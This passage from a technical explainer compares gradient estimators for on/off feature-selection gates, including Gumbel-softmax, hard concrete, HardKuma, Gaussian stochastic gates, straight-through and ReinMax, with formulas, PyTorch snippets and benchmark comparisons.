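also known as the binary Concrete distribution. REBAR uses the same soft gate in its correction term, but here it replaces the hard gate altogether.

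The soft gate exceeds 0.5 exactly when the number inside the logistic function is positive. Dividing by the temperature τ doesn't change its sign, so the condition is ln(u/(1−u)) > −θ, or u > 1 − σ(θ). This happens with probability σ(θ) at every temperature, so rounding a soft gate gives a Bernoulli gate with the original p.

The table applies this to the five-word review. A gate now opens when u exceeds 1 − p, so each u in the table is one minus the earlier random number, which gives the same hard mask as before.

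| | Slow | start | but | wonderful | ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening probability p | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Random number u | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Soft gate, τ = 1 | 0.123 | 0.171 | 0.091 | 0.961 | 0.326 |
| Soft gate, τ = 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.998 | 0.189 |
| Soft gate, τ = 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Hard gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

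A soft gate's average value differs from p. At τ = 1, the average is 0.18 for a gate with p = 0.1 and 0.28 for one with p = 0.2. As the temperature rises, every gate approaches 0.5, so the predictor receives part of every feature.

Paranjape and colleagues print the two-class formula incorrectly, with one Gumbel number and with ln p in place of the logit. With this version, the gate value would exceed 0.5 only 59% of the time for a sentence with p = 0.9, and only 63% of the time even for a sentence with p = 1. This may be just a misprint, since their code could use the standard formula.

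### An unbiased gradient of a different loss

Backpropagation through the soft gate gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of E[f(z̃)], the average loss under soft masks. But the selector is supposed to minimise E[f(z)], the average loss under hard masks, and the estimate is biased for the gradient of that loss. Maddison and colleagues draw this distinction.

For one gate it is possible to write the bias down. The slope of the soft gate is z̃(1−z̃)/τ, and changing variables from u to the gate's value s gives

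$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f(\tilde z)}{\partial\theta}\right]=\int_0^1 f'(s)\;q\!\left(\tau\ln\frac{s}{1-s}-\theta\right)ds,\qquad q(x)=\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big).$$

As τ falls to 0, the weight q becomes the constant p(1−p) and the integral becomes p(1−p)[f(1) − f(0)], which is the exact gradient. At any τ above 0, the weight varies with s. For a gate at p = 0.5, it is largest at s = 0.5 and falls to 0 at both ends, so the estimate gives too little weight to changes in the loss when the gate is almost fully closed or open. Even for a linear loss, this gate's relaxed gradient at τ = 1 is two thirds of the true one.

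A curved loss can make this worse. Take the confident predictor from before, whose logit for "positive" is 5.99 times the gate for "wonderful". Its loss falls steeply near a closed gate, with a slope of −3.0, and has almost levelled off by the time the gate is half open, where the slope is −0.29. The steep part is where the weight is smallest. Numerical integration at p = 0.5 gives these values:

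| Estimate | Mean | Bias | Standard deviation | Share of soft gates between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft gate, τ = 1 | −0.088 | 0.085 | 0.080 | 80% |
| Soft gate, τ = 0.5 | −0.133 | 0.039 | 0.156 | 50% |
| Soft gate, τ = 0.1 | −0.170 | 0.002 | 0.475 | 11% |
| Score function, no baseline | −0.173 | 0 | 0.174 | – |

The last column shows why the noise grows. At τ = 0.1, most soft gates sit almost exactly at 0 or 1, where their slope is close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to the average. Nearly all of it comes from the few gates that land in between, which have slopes of up to 1/(4τ) = 2.5. When τ is small, the variance is roughly proportional to 1/τ.

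The best temperature therefore depends on how much averaging the training does. With a single mask, τ = 1 has the lowest root-mean-square error, about 0.12. With an average over 100 masks, the error is 0.042 at τ = 0.5 and 0.048 at τ = 0.1, but 0.086 at τ = 1, where nearly all of it is bias.

The plain score function looks like the better choice for this one gate, but not for many gates. In the earlier additive example, its ratio of noise to signal was about 16 for a 256-token review. If the loss is also linear in each soft gate, its slope with respect to one gate doesn't depend on the others, so the Gumbel-softmax ratio is 0.83 at τ = 0.5, whether there are two gates or 256. Real losses mix the gates, which brings some of the noise back, but limiting how noise grows with the number of gates is still the main attraction of a relaxation. The drawback is that the predictor's behavior on half-open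 gates now affects the mean of the estimate, whereas in REBAR it affected only the noise.

### Choosing and lowering the temperature

To train generative models, Jang and colleagues lower the temperature with the schedule τ = max(0.5, e^(−rt)), where t counts training steps and r is 0.0001 or 0.00001. The temperature starts at 1 and reaches its floor after about 7,000 steps at the faster rate or 69,000 at the slower one. The gradients start out smooth but with a large bias, and become noisier and less biased as the temperature falls. The floor keeps the variance from growing without limit but leaves some bias. For a second task, predicting the bottom half of a digit from the top half, they found no need to lower the temperature and kept τ = 1.

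Maddison and colleagues used fixed temperatures throughout and did not find annealing important. They recommend starting the temperature search near τ = 2/3. For a two-way gate, they also give a theoretical upper limit of τ = 1, because the density of the soft gate has no peak between 0 and 1 at or below that temperature. At higher temperatures, the gate can settle on a precise value such as 0.4, which can carry far more than one bit of information.

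In these benchmarks, relaxations did well but were not always best. Jang and colleagues report a test loss of 105.0 for Gumbel-softmax on a digit model with 200 on/off variables, against 109.7 for the best score-function method they tried. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with a score-function estimator that has a learned baseline. The relaxation did better on a nonlinear model with one layer of variables (92.1 against 93.8) but much worse on a linear model with two layers (102.1 against 92.9).

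### Gates that can be exactly 0 or 1

A soft gate from the formula above gets close to 0 but never reaches it. Strictly speaking, it ranks the features and removes none of them. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, wanted true zeros in order to prune the weights of a network. Their hard concrete gate stretches the soft gate slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips it:

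$$\bar s=\gamma+(\zeta-\gamma)\,\tilde z,\qquad z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\bar s)\big),\qquad \gamma=-0.1,\ \ \zeta=1.1,\ \ \tau=\tfrac23 .$$

With these settings, any soft value below 1/12 becomes exactly 0 and any value above 11/12 becomes exactly 1. For the draw in the table, the gates are 0, 0.003, 0, 1 and 0.20.

The chance that a gate is not zero has a closed form, so the sparsity penalty still needs no sampling. The gate is non-zero when z̃ > 1/12, which means θ + ln(u/(1−u)) > −τ ln 11. The probability of that is

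$$P(z\neq 0)=\sigma\!\Big(\theta-\tau\ln\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\Big)=\sigma(\theta+1.60).$$

By symmetry, the gate is exactly 1 with probability σ(θ − 1.60). At θ = 0, it is 0 in 17% of draws, 1 in another 17%, and in between in the remaining 66%. The penalty is the same for an in-between value as for a fully open gate. At θ = −2.2, the penalty is 0.1λ for a Bernoulli gate and 0.35λ for a hard concrete one, so a λ tuned for one type of gate doesn't carry over to the other.

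When a gate is clipped, its gradient for that draw is zero. Training still works because the next pass draws a new random number, which can leave the gate unclipped and give it a nonzero gradient. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) uses hard concrete gates in its explanation method.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, apply the same stretch and clip to a different starting distribution, the Kumaraswamy, and call the result HardKuma. The Kumaraswamy distribution lives between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. A sample and the chance of an exact zero, with the same stretch as before, are

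$$k=\Big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\Big)^{1/a},\qquad P(z=0)=1-\Big(1-\big(\tfrac{1}{12}\big)^{a}\Big)^{b}.$$

At a = b = 0.5, a gate is exactly 0 in 16% of draws and exactly 1 in 21%. The second parameter lets the selector adjust how much probability lies between 0 and 1, whereas a hard concrete gate with a fixed temperature has only an adjustable logit.

Bastings and colleagues correctly describe their gradient as unbiased, in the sense that it is unbiased for the loss under HardKuma gates. They present HardKuma as the gate in their model, not as an approximation to a Bernoulli gate, so this is the loss they mean to minimise. That choice removes the bias by definition, but it also makes partly selected words a permanent part of the model.

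They also replace the fixed λ with one that adjusts itself. It rises while the expected share of selected words is above a chosen target and falls while it is below. On beer reviews, they compared HardKuma with their own version of Lei and colleagues' Bernoulli gates and measured the share of selected words that fell inside the human annotations:

| Aspect of the beer | Text selected | Bernoulli gates with REINFORCE | HardKuma |
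|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 13% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Palate | 7% | 80.5% | 89.8% |

On film reviews with five grades of sentiment, HardKuma reached a test accuracy of 45.8% with about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for the Bernoulli model and 47.4% for a classifier given the full text. HardKuma also dropped relatively more of the neutral words. The gradient estimator may not be the only cause of these differences, because the two models' gates also follow different distributions and HardKuma used the self-adjusting λ. Bastings and colleagues tried that λ with the Bernoulli model, but it made the model unstable.

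### Gaussian gates and the argument about tails

*Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), by Yamada and colleagues, drops the logistic function altogether. The gate is a trainable number plus Gaussian noise, clipped to the range from 0 to 1:

$$z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\mu+\varepsilon)\big),\quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad P(z>0)=\Phi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where σ now stands for the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training starts at μ = 0.5 with σ = 0.5, so each gate begins with a 16% chance of being exactly 0 and a 16% chance of being exactly 1. The slope of the gate with respect to μ is 1 when the gate is between the two ends and 0 otherwise.

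Yamada and colleagues argue that logistic noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise, which makes hard concrete gates more variable and leads them to select different features from one run to the next. This can't matter much at the start of training, because clipping keeps both gates between 0 and 1 and their variances are similar, 0.13 for the Gaussian gate and 0.15 for a hard concrete gate at θ = 0. The tails matter once a gate has nearly closed. If opening the gate takes noise more than three standard deviations above its mean, a Gaussian gate still opens in 0.13% of draws and a logistic one in 0.43%. With 500 useless features, a mask would include on average fewer than one of them with Gaussian gates and about two with logistic gates.

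Louizos and colleagues had already objected to clipped Gaussians on other grounds. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it often produces intermediate values and poorly approximates a gate that is either on or off. Both points can be true because pruning and feature selection have different goals. In pruning, it hardly matters which weights remain as long as enough are removed, while in feature selection the result is the set of features that remain.

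The evidence on selected features favors the Gaussian gate over the hard concrete one. Yamada and colleagues trained networks from 20 random starting points to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, with the penalty tuned to keep about six pixels. The number of pixels selected had a variance of 1 with Gaussian gates and 3.8 with hard concrete gates, and the Gaussian gates chose much the same pixels each time. Average accuracy was nearly equal, at 92.4% and 91.7% respectively. On breast cancer survival data with 221 features, the Gaussian gates kept 2 features and the hard concrete gates kept 14, and the Gaussian-gate model ranked patients slightly better (a concordance index of 0.633 against 0.615). The difference in the number of features kept may partly reflect how each penalty was tuned. All of these tests used one set of gates for the whole data set, so they don't show how the two types compare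 when a selector network sets the gates separately for each input.

Noise allows a closed gate to reopen. Without it, a gate whose μ has fallen below 0 stays at 0, because its slope there is zero. With σ = 0.5 and μ = −0.3, the gate still lands between 0 and 1 in 27% of draws and receives a gradient in those draws. In the same experiments, Yamada and colleagues fitted a linear regression with 60 samples and saw a useful feature's gate close early and reopen after about 4,000 passes through the data, whereas in the noiseless version an eliminated feature never returned.

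*Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2023) makes μ the output of a network instead of a free parameter. The network takes only context variables as input, such as a patient's age, and not the features being selected. In one example, the task is to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s at various rotations, with the angle as the context. A single shared set of gates has to keep pixels all around the image because the informative stroke can be anywhere, while the conditional gates keep a small group of pixels that moves with the angle. Because the mask depends only on the context, a reader can see which features matter at a given age without averaging over individual patients. The network can also produce masks for ages missing from the training data. Sristi and colleagues say they prefer Gaussian noise to Gumbel-softmax because of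 the consistency of the selected features.

*GRAFT* keeps Yamada and colleagues' original setup for survival prediction. It sets λ = 0.01 and, at test time, replaces the random gate with min(1, max(0, μ)).

### Training on soft masks and reporting hard ones

*GRAFT* describes that test-time value as the gate's expected value, but it is the clipped mean, which differs from the mean of the clipped values. With σ = 0.5, a gate at μ = 0 lets through 0.20 of its feature on average during training, and the rest of the model is trained with that input, but the gate lets nothing through at test time.

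All the relaxations have some version of this gap. Suppose the soft gate for "wonderful" settles at 0.3. The confident predictor then gives the correct label a probability of 0.86, so opening the gate further would reduce the loss only slightly, and a penalty may push the other way. Rounding the gate to 0 lowers the probability to 0.5 and leaves the explanation without the only word the soft model was using. Maddison and colleagues measured the effect by training the same network at different temperatures and scoring it with both soft and hard variables. At high temperatures, the units tended to take intermediate values, and the score got worse when the variables were made discrete.

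The rule for turning soft values into a list of features is a separate decision, and it can change the list:

| Method | Rule for reporting features |
|---|---|
| Paranjape and colleagues | A fixed share of the sentences, highest probabilities first |
| Bastings and colleagues | Every word with a non-zero gate, after setting each gate to 0, to 1 or to an average value, depending on which outcome is likeliest |
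| Yamada and colleagues | Non-zero gates after removing the noise, with a cutoff such as 0.5 if the gates have not settled |
| Ellinson and colleagues | Values above 0.5 |

For the hard concrete draw of 0, 0.003, 0, 1 and 0.20, counting non-zero gates gives three selected words, while a cutoff of 0.5 gives one. The non-zero count is a safer description of what the predictor received, because even a small gate may pass on usable information, and the gate's value may itself carry information about the label. A cutoff gives a cleaner list but requires checking that the predictor still works on the rounded mask. Lowering the temperature reduces the difference between the soft and rounded gates. A straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax removes this difference in the forward pass by giving the predictor the rounded gate, and uses the soft gate only for the gradient.

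Some ways of filling in removed features don't work with soft masks. Senetaire and colleagues, for example, use random draws from a model that conditions on the remaining pixels, and a gate of 0.3 doesn't determine whether the model should treat a pixel's value as known. Deleting words has the same problem. Multiplying a feature by its gate, which fades the feature towards zero, works for any gate value, which is one reason relaxed gates are so often used with zeros as the replacement.

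### Blending instead of sampling

Hide&Seek, the model by Ellinson and colleagues that blends each feature with a random replacement, needs neither Gumbel noise nor a temperature. For a feature x with mask value m, the blend is

$$m\,x+(1-m)\,\hat x,$$

where x̂ is a value of the same feature drawn at random from the data. The randomness is all in x̂, whose distribution doesn't depend on the selector, so backpropagation gives an unbiased gradient of the loss that Hide&Seek actually trains on. That loss never involves a hard mask, however, so the gap between soft training and hard reporting remains.

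If x and x̂ are independent and have the same variance, the correlation between a partly selected feature's blend and its original value is m/√(m² + (1−m)²). This is 0.99 at m = 0.9, 0.71 at m = 0.5, 0.39 at m = 0.3 and 0.11 at m = 0.1. Just under the reporting cutoff of 0.5, the blend still accounts for about half of the original feature's variance, so falling below the cutoff doesn't guarantee that the predictor ignored the feature.

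Ellinson and colleagues would have preferred to draw the replacement values x̂ to fit the selected features, but this is possible only with hard masks. They instead draw each replacement independently of the other features, so if two features are strongly correlated, a blend can combine values that never occur together in the data.

In tests on three artificial data sets, Hide&Seek found 97% to 99% of the relevant features, and 3% to 4% of its selections were wrong. Each data set had 11 features, and the sign of one decided which of the others affected the label. REAL-X found 88% to 98% of the relevant features, and 4% to 15% of its selections were wrong. A typical run took 5 seconds for Hide&Seek, 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. Only part of Hide&Seek's speed advantage over REAL-X and INVASE can come from its simpler gradient, because the REAL-X network had 17 times as many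 parameters and the INVASE network 30 times as many. L2X, a Gumbel-softmax method with the same number of parameters as REAL-X, took 3 seconds.

The advantage was smaller on real credit card records with artificial labels, where many features are strongly correlated. Hide&Seek still had the best balance between finding the right features and avoiding wrong ones on the three data sets with a switching feature. On one of the simpler data sets, INVASE identified exactly the right features, while Hide&Seek found 67% of them and 26% of its selections were wrong.

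## Why does the straight-through gradient work, and what does ReinMax add?

A soft gate gives the selector a gradient, but the predictor then has to train on partly removed features. The straight-through estimator avoids this. It runs the predictor on a hard mask and then, in the backward pass only, treats each sampled gate as if it were its own opening probability. For one gate, the estimate is

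$$g=f'(z)\,p(1-p),$$

where f′(z) is the slope of the loss at the sampled value of the gate. The predictor must have such a slope even though it only ever receives gates of 0 or 1, which again rules out deleting words from the text.

### Hard gates forward, soft slopes backward

In the PyTorch library, the estimator takes three lines:

```python
p = torch.sigmoid(theta)
z_hard = torch.bernoulli(p)
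z = z_hard + (p - p.detach())
```

`detach()` keeps a number's value but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant. The bracket is therefore exactly 0 in the forward pass and has the derivative of p in the backward pass.

Jang and colleagues proposed a Gumbel variant, which takes its slope from the soft gate that produced the hard one:

```python
u = torch.rand_like(theta)
z_soft = torch.sigmoid((theta + torch.log(u) - torch.log1p(-u)) / tau)
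z_hard = (z_soft > 0.5).float()
z = z_hard + (z_soft - z_soft.detach())
```

This estimate is f′(z) · z̃(1−z̃)/τ, so two draws with the same hard mask can give different gradients. In the earlier draw for the five-word review at τ = 0.5, the gate for "ending" had a soft value of 0.189. The predictor would receive 0, and the estimator would multiply the slope f′(z) by 0.31, compared with 0.24 for plain straight-through. For "wonderful", whose soft gate was 0.998, this estimator's factor is 0.003 and plain straight-through's is 0.09.

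*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) introduced the name "straight-through" and credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The paper's preferred version passes f′(z) directly to the logit without the factor p(1−p), which worked better in the experiments. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that both versions go by the same name. For a gate with p = 0.05, leaving out the factor makes the gradient 21 times as large. The analysis below keeps the factor because the average estimate cannot match the true gradient without it.

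### What the slope replaces

The exact gradient for one gate is p(1−p)[f(1) − f(0)], where f(1) − f(0) is the change in loss from turning the gate on. Measuring that change for every gate of a 256-token review would take 256 extra runs of the predictor, each with one gate flipped. A single backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to all 256 gates, and straight-through uses each slope to estimate how much flipping that gate would change the loss. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) derives the estimator in this way for networks of on/off units.

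Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, extend the argument to a choice among any number of options. Let D be the sampled choice, written as a vector with a 1 in the chosen position and 0 elsewhere. Let Iᵢ be the vector for option i, and πᵢ its probability. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0, and subtracting the average loss from every f(Iᵢ) leaves the gradient unchanged:

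$$\nabla=\sum_i f(I_i)\,\frac{d\pi_i}{d\theta}=\sum_i\sum_j \pi_j\,\big[f(I_i)-f(I_j)\big]\,\frac{d\pi_i}{d\theta}.$$

The true gradient is thus a weighted sum of differences in loss between pairs of options. Now replace each difference with the slope at Iⱼ times the step from Iⱼ to Iᵢ:

$$\sum_i\sum_j \pi_j\,\nabla f(I_j)\cdot(I_i-I_j)\,\frac{d\pi_i}{d\theta}=\sum_j\pi_j\,\nabla f(I_j)\cdot\frac{d\pi}{d\theta}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla f(D)\cdot\frac{d\pi}{d\theta}\Big].$$

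The terms with Iⱼ drop out because the derivatives sum to 0, and the sum of Iᵢ dπᵢ/dθ is the derivative of the vector π. The right-hand side is the average of the straight-through estimate, so all of the estimate's bias comes from using a one-sided slope in place of a difference.

A gate has only two options, and the average reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=p(1-p)\big[p\,f'(1)+(1-p)\,f'(0)\big].$$

The slope at the gate's current value (0 when closed, 1 when open) estimates the effect of switching the gate to the other value.

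These forecasts are exact if the loss is linear in each gate while the others stay fixed, even when gates interact. For example, if two words lower the loss by 0.3 only as a pair, through the loss term −0.3z₁z₂, the slope for the first gate is −0.3z₂, which is exactly the effect of opening it. Straight-through can also be much less noisy than the score function. In the earlier additive example, it has no noise if the loss is also linear in each gate.

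Curvature in the loss can give the straight-through gradient the wrong sign, which can do more harm than a wrong scale. This can happen even with a single layer of units, where Bengio and colleagues state that the sign is right. For example, the loss f(z) = (z − 0.45)² is lower with the gate closed, since f(0) = 0.2025 and f(1) = 0.3025. The slopes are −0.9 at 0 and 1.1 at 1, so the average estimate is p(1−p)(2p − 0.9), which is negative for any p below 0.45. Gradient descent therefore raises p whenever it falls below 0.45, and training settles there instead of closing the gate. The sign is right when the loss only rises or only falls between 0 and 1.

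### Averaging the slopes at both ends

Liu and colleagues' ReinMax replaces each difference with the average of the slopes at its two ends:

$$f(I_i)-f(I_j)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\big[\nabla f(I_i)+\nabla f(I_j)\big]\cdot(I_i-I_j).$$

In numerical analysis, the one-sided rule is the forward Euler method and the two-sided rule is Heun's method. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains them more simply as two ways to approximate the area under the slope of f between 0 and 1, which equals f(1) − f(0). Straight-through uses a rectangle whose height is the slope at one end, and ReinMax uses a trapezoid. The trapezoidal rule is exact when the slope is a straight line, so ReinMax is unbiased for any loss that is quadratic in each gate. Otherwise, the error in its estimate of the difference is one twelfth of the third derivative of f at some point between 0 and 1.

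A single run of the predictor gives the slope at only one end, so ReinMax weights the slopes in such a way that the average over draws comes out right. Liu and colleagues write the estimator as twice the straight-through formula evaluated at the midpoint between π and D, minus half the ordinary straight-through estimate. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, simplify this to

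$$g=\tfrac12\Big[\operatorname{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^{\top}+(D-\pi)(D-\pi)^{\top}\Big]\nabla f(D).$$

Straight-through multiplies the slope by the covariance matrix of D, diag(π) − ππᵀ. ReinMax averages that matrix with an estimate of it from the single sample D. In code, Liu and colleagues' algorithm is:

```python
pi0 = theta.softmax(-1)
D   = sample_one_hot(pi0)
mid = (D + (theta / tau).softmax(-1)) / 2
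pi1 = ((mid.log() - theta).detach() + theta).softmax(-1)
pi2 = 2 * pi1 - pi0 / 2
D   = D + (pi2 - pi2.detach())
```

The fourth line gives `pi1` the value of the midpoint and makes backpropagation treat it as a softmax of the logits at that point.

For one gate the matrix becomes p(1−p) + (z−p)², and everything collapses to

$$g=\tfrac12\,f'(z)\,|z-p|=\begin{cases}f'(1)\,(1-p)/2 & \text{if the gate opens,}\\ f'(0)\,p/2 & \text{if it stays closed.}\end{cases}$$

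The average is p(1−p)[f′(0) + f′(1)]/2. With independent gates the same formula holds for each of them, and the code needs only one line after the hard sample:

```python
z = z_hard + (z_hard - p).abs().detach() / 2 * (theta - theta.detach())
```

At p = 0.5, the factor is 0.25 whether or not the gate opens, so ReinMax and straight-through give identical gradients on every draw. A selector whose logits start at 0 therefore begins training the same way under both, and the gradients diverge as the gate probabilities move away from 0.5.

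How much the second slope helps depends on the predictor. The table compares average gradients for "wonderful" under two predictors. The moderate predictor's logit is 2.2 times the gate, so it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 when the gate is open. The confident predictor is the earlier one, whose logit is 5.99 times the gate.

| Predictor | p | True gradient | Straight-through | ReinMax |
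|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.1 | −0.053 | −0.091 | −0.059 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | −0.147 | −0.165 | −0.165 |
| Moderate | 0.9 | −0.053 | −0.028 | −0.059 |
| Confident | 0.1 | −0.062 | −0.243 | −0.135 |
| Confident | 0.5 | −0.173 | −0.376 | −0.376 |
| Confident | 0.9 | −0.062 | −0.028 | −0.135 |

With the moderate predictor, ReinMax overstates the gradient by 12% at every p, while straight-through overstates it when the gate is mostly closed and understates it when the gate is mostly open. With the confident predictor, ReinMax more than doubles the gradient because a trapezoid fits the sharply curved loss badly. At p = 0.9, it's further from the true gradient than straight-through. But for a single gate, ReinMax is off by the same factor at every p, as if the word were worth 1.50 instead of 0.69. The value implied by straight-through falls from 3.0 to 0.01 as the gate opens, which matters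 once a penalty λ competes with it.

As with soft gates, part of the bias comes from how the predictor's formula behaves between hard masks, as Gourevitch and colleagues also note. Adding cz(1−z) to the loss doesn't change its value at 0 or 1, but it shifts the average straight-through gradient by p(1−p)(1−2p)c. The average ReinMax gradient stays the same because the changes in slope at the two ends cancel, but an asymmetric term such as cz²(1−z) would shift it.

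Wang and Bui tried other weights for the two slopes and found that equal weights trained best, which is consistent with the trapezoid rule. Simpson's rule is more accurate because it also uses the slope at a half-open gate. For the confident predictor, it gives a difference of −0.692, against a true value of −0.691. But it would require running the predictor on half-open gates, which straight-through methods avoid, and each gate would need its own run.

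### The cost for nearly closed gates

Most gates in a sparse explanation are nearly closed, and ReinMax is noisy for such gates. For example, with the loss f(z) = z and p = 0.05, the slope is always 1, so straight-through returns the exact gradient, 0.0475, on every draw. ReinMax returns 0.475 in the 5% of draws where the gate opens and 0.025 in the rest. Its average is also 0.0475, half of which comes from the draws where the gate opens, but its standard deviation is 0.098, about twice the gradient.

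For an on/off gate, ReinMax equals the straight-through estimate divided by twice the probability of the sampled value. Liu and colleagues discuss a similar rule for variables with n options, which divides by n times that probability, and attribute it to two earlier papers. They argue against it because a rare option makes the estimate unstable, and ReinMax clearly did better in their tests on variables with many options. Those tests do not apply to on/off gates, because with n = 2 ReinMax is the same as the older rule, only derived differently.

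The instability is limited because the factor |z−p|/2 never exceeds one half. With a curved loss, ReinMax can also vary less than straight-through. For the confident predictor at p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.043 for ReinMax and 0.080 for straight-through. At p = 0.9, straight-through remains at 0.080, but ReinMax rises to 0.40 because the loss is steep on the rare draws when the gate is closed.

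### Gumbel-Rao and quieter versions of ReinMax

In straight-through Gumbel-softmax, many values of the random number u lead to the same hard gate, but each gives a different soft slope, which adds noise to the gradient. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, reduce this noise by averaging the slope over the values of u that would have produced the sampled gate. They draw the hard gate, then redraw u K times from its distribution given that gate, which is the same conditional draw that REBAR uses. They recompute only the soft slope, so the predictor still runs once. Their estimator, Gumbel-Rao, has the same mean as the original and, by the Rao-Blackwell theorem, cannot have higher variance.

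They write that the derivative should also pass through the redrawn noise. But they also say that the method reduces to straight-through Gumbel-softmax when K = 1, which would not be true if the derivative included that path. The public implementations, which Wang and Bui follow, omit the path through the noise and so compute the correct average.

As the temperature τ approaches 0, Gumbel-Rao turns into ReinMax. Only draws very near the threshold then have any slope. If p is the probability that the gate opens, these draws contribute p(1−p) to the expected slope, half from open gates and half from closed ones. Dividing the open half by p gives (1−p)/2, and dividing the closed half by 1−p gives p/2. These are ReinMax's two factors. ReinMax therefore has the low bias of a low-temperature Gumbel gate without the noise from the soft slope.

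The next table shows what this means for the gate with f(z) = z and p = 0.05, where the true gradient is 0.0475. The Gumbel-Rao rows assume a very large K.

| Estimator | Value if open | Value if closed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | varies | varies | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | varies | varies | 0.048 | 0.28 |
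| Gumbel-Rao, τ = 1 | 0.191 | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.027 |
| ReinMax | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.0475 | 0.098 |
| ReinMax-Rao, τ = 1 | 0.305 | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.051 |

ReinMax-Rao, in the last row, is one of two estimators with which Wang and Bui try to quieten ReinMax. They start by rewriting ReinMax as two straight-through estimates:

$$g_{\text{ReinMax}}=2\,g_{\text{ST}}(D,\theta_D)-\tfrac12\,g_{\text{ST}}(D,\theta),\qquad \theta_D=\ln\frac{\pi+D}{2}.$$

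The logits θ_D change with the sampled D, and Wang and Bui attribute the noise in ReinMax to this term. In a small image model, ReinMax had a standard deviation of 7.4 over 1,024 samples, compared with 2.7 for straight-through. Replacing D inside θ_D with the most probable option reduced ReinMax's standard deviation to 2.9, but made the estimator too biased to be useful for training.

ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy term with Gumbel-Rao at the same logits, and ReinMax-CV keeps the term but adds a control variate with scale η:

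$$g_{\text{Rao}}=2\,g_{\text{GR}}(\theta_D)-\tfrac12\,g_{\text{ST}}(D,\theta),$$

$$g_{\text{CV}}=2\big[g_{\text{ST}}(D,\theta_D)-\eta\,g_{\text{STGS}}(\theta_D)+\eta\,g_{\text{GR}}(\theta_D)\big]-\tfrac12\,g_{\text{ST}}(D,\theta).$$

GR stands for Gumbel-Rao and STGS for straight-through Gumbel-softmax. These forms follow from substituting into the ReinMax formula, but Wang and Bui print θ_D instead of θ in the last term of ReinMax-Rao and omit the factor of 2 from ReinMax-CV. For the nearly closed gate in the table, ReinMax-Rao halves the noise but makes the average gradient 70% too large.

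Wang and Bui measured both bias and noise against exact gradients. ReinMax had the least bias and the most noise, ReinMax-Rao had the most bias and the least noise, and ReinMax-CV fell in between on both. The ReinMax-CV result is puzzling because a control variate should not change the bias. This one should not have reduced the noise either. For a given input, ReinMax depends only on D, so if the two Gumbel terms have the same average for every D, their difference is uncorrelated with ReinMax and can only add noise. The measured drop in noise and the extra bias both suggest that the two averages don't match in practice. Wang and Bui attribute this to the missing derivative through the redrawn noise, but a mismatch in how the two terms draw their noise may be a better explanation.

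### Results on benchmarks

Nearly all the tests again use generative models of images. The scores here are the negative of the likelihood bound, so lower is better.

Plain straight-through does poorly on Jang and colleagues' digit model. It scored 116.0 (lower is better), compared with 111.5 for its Gumbel variant and 105.0 for soft Gumbel-softmax. The best score-function method, the unbiased estimator from *MuProp* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2015), scored 109.7. Gu and colleagues had concluded from their own tests that unbiased estimators are more reliable, but MuProp and straight-through tied at 58.9 on Jang and colleagues' other task, predicting the bottom half of a digit.

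Gumbel-Rao helps most at temperatures where straight-through Gumbel-softmax is too noisy to train. Paulus and colleagues trained a model to work out the structure of short arithmetic expressions. At τ = 0.01, its accuracy was 38.8% with straight-through Gumbel-softmax and about 66% with Gumbel-Rao, while at τ = 1 the two were within about a percentage point of each other. For image models with on/off variables and batches of 20, Gumbel-Rao improved the loss only from 100.7 to 100.5, and soft Gumbel-softmax reached a lower loss than either, 98.2.

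Liu and colleagues' simplest test has 128 gates, each with a loss of |z − 0.45| raised to the power 1.5, 2 or 3. The best solution closes every gate. Straight-through did badly in all three cases because, by the one-gate formula, its average gradient is zero at p = 0.47, 0.45 and 0.40 respectively, and training gets stuck there. ReinMax came close to the best solution each time. Its average gradient is half the true one for the power 1.5, exact for 2 and twice the true one for 3, so it always has the right sign.

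On six models of digits, whose variables had between 4 and 64 options, ReinMax averaged a training loss of 103.2, compared with 105.2 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 116.7 for straight-through. It took no more time or memory than straight-through. On the arithmetic task, ReinMax reached 68.1% accuracy (±1.2) and straight-through Gumbel-softmax reached 67.3% (±2.5), a difference within the spread between runs.

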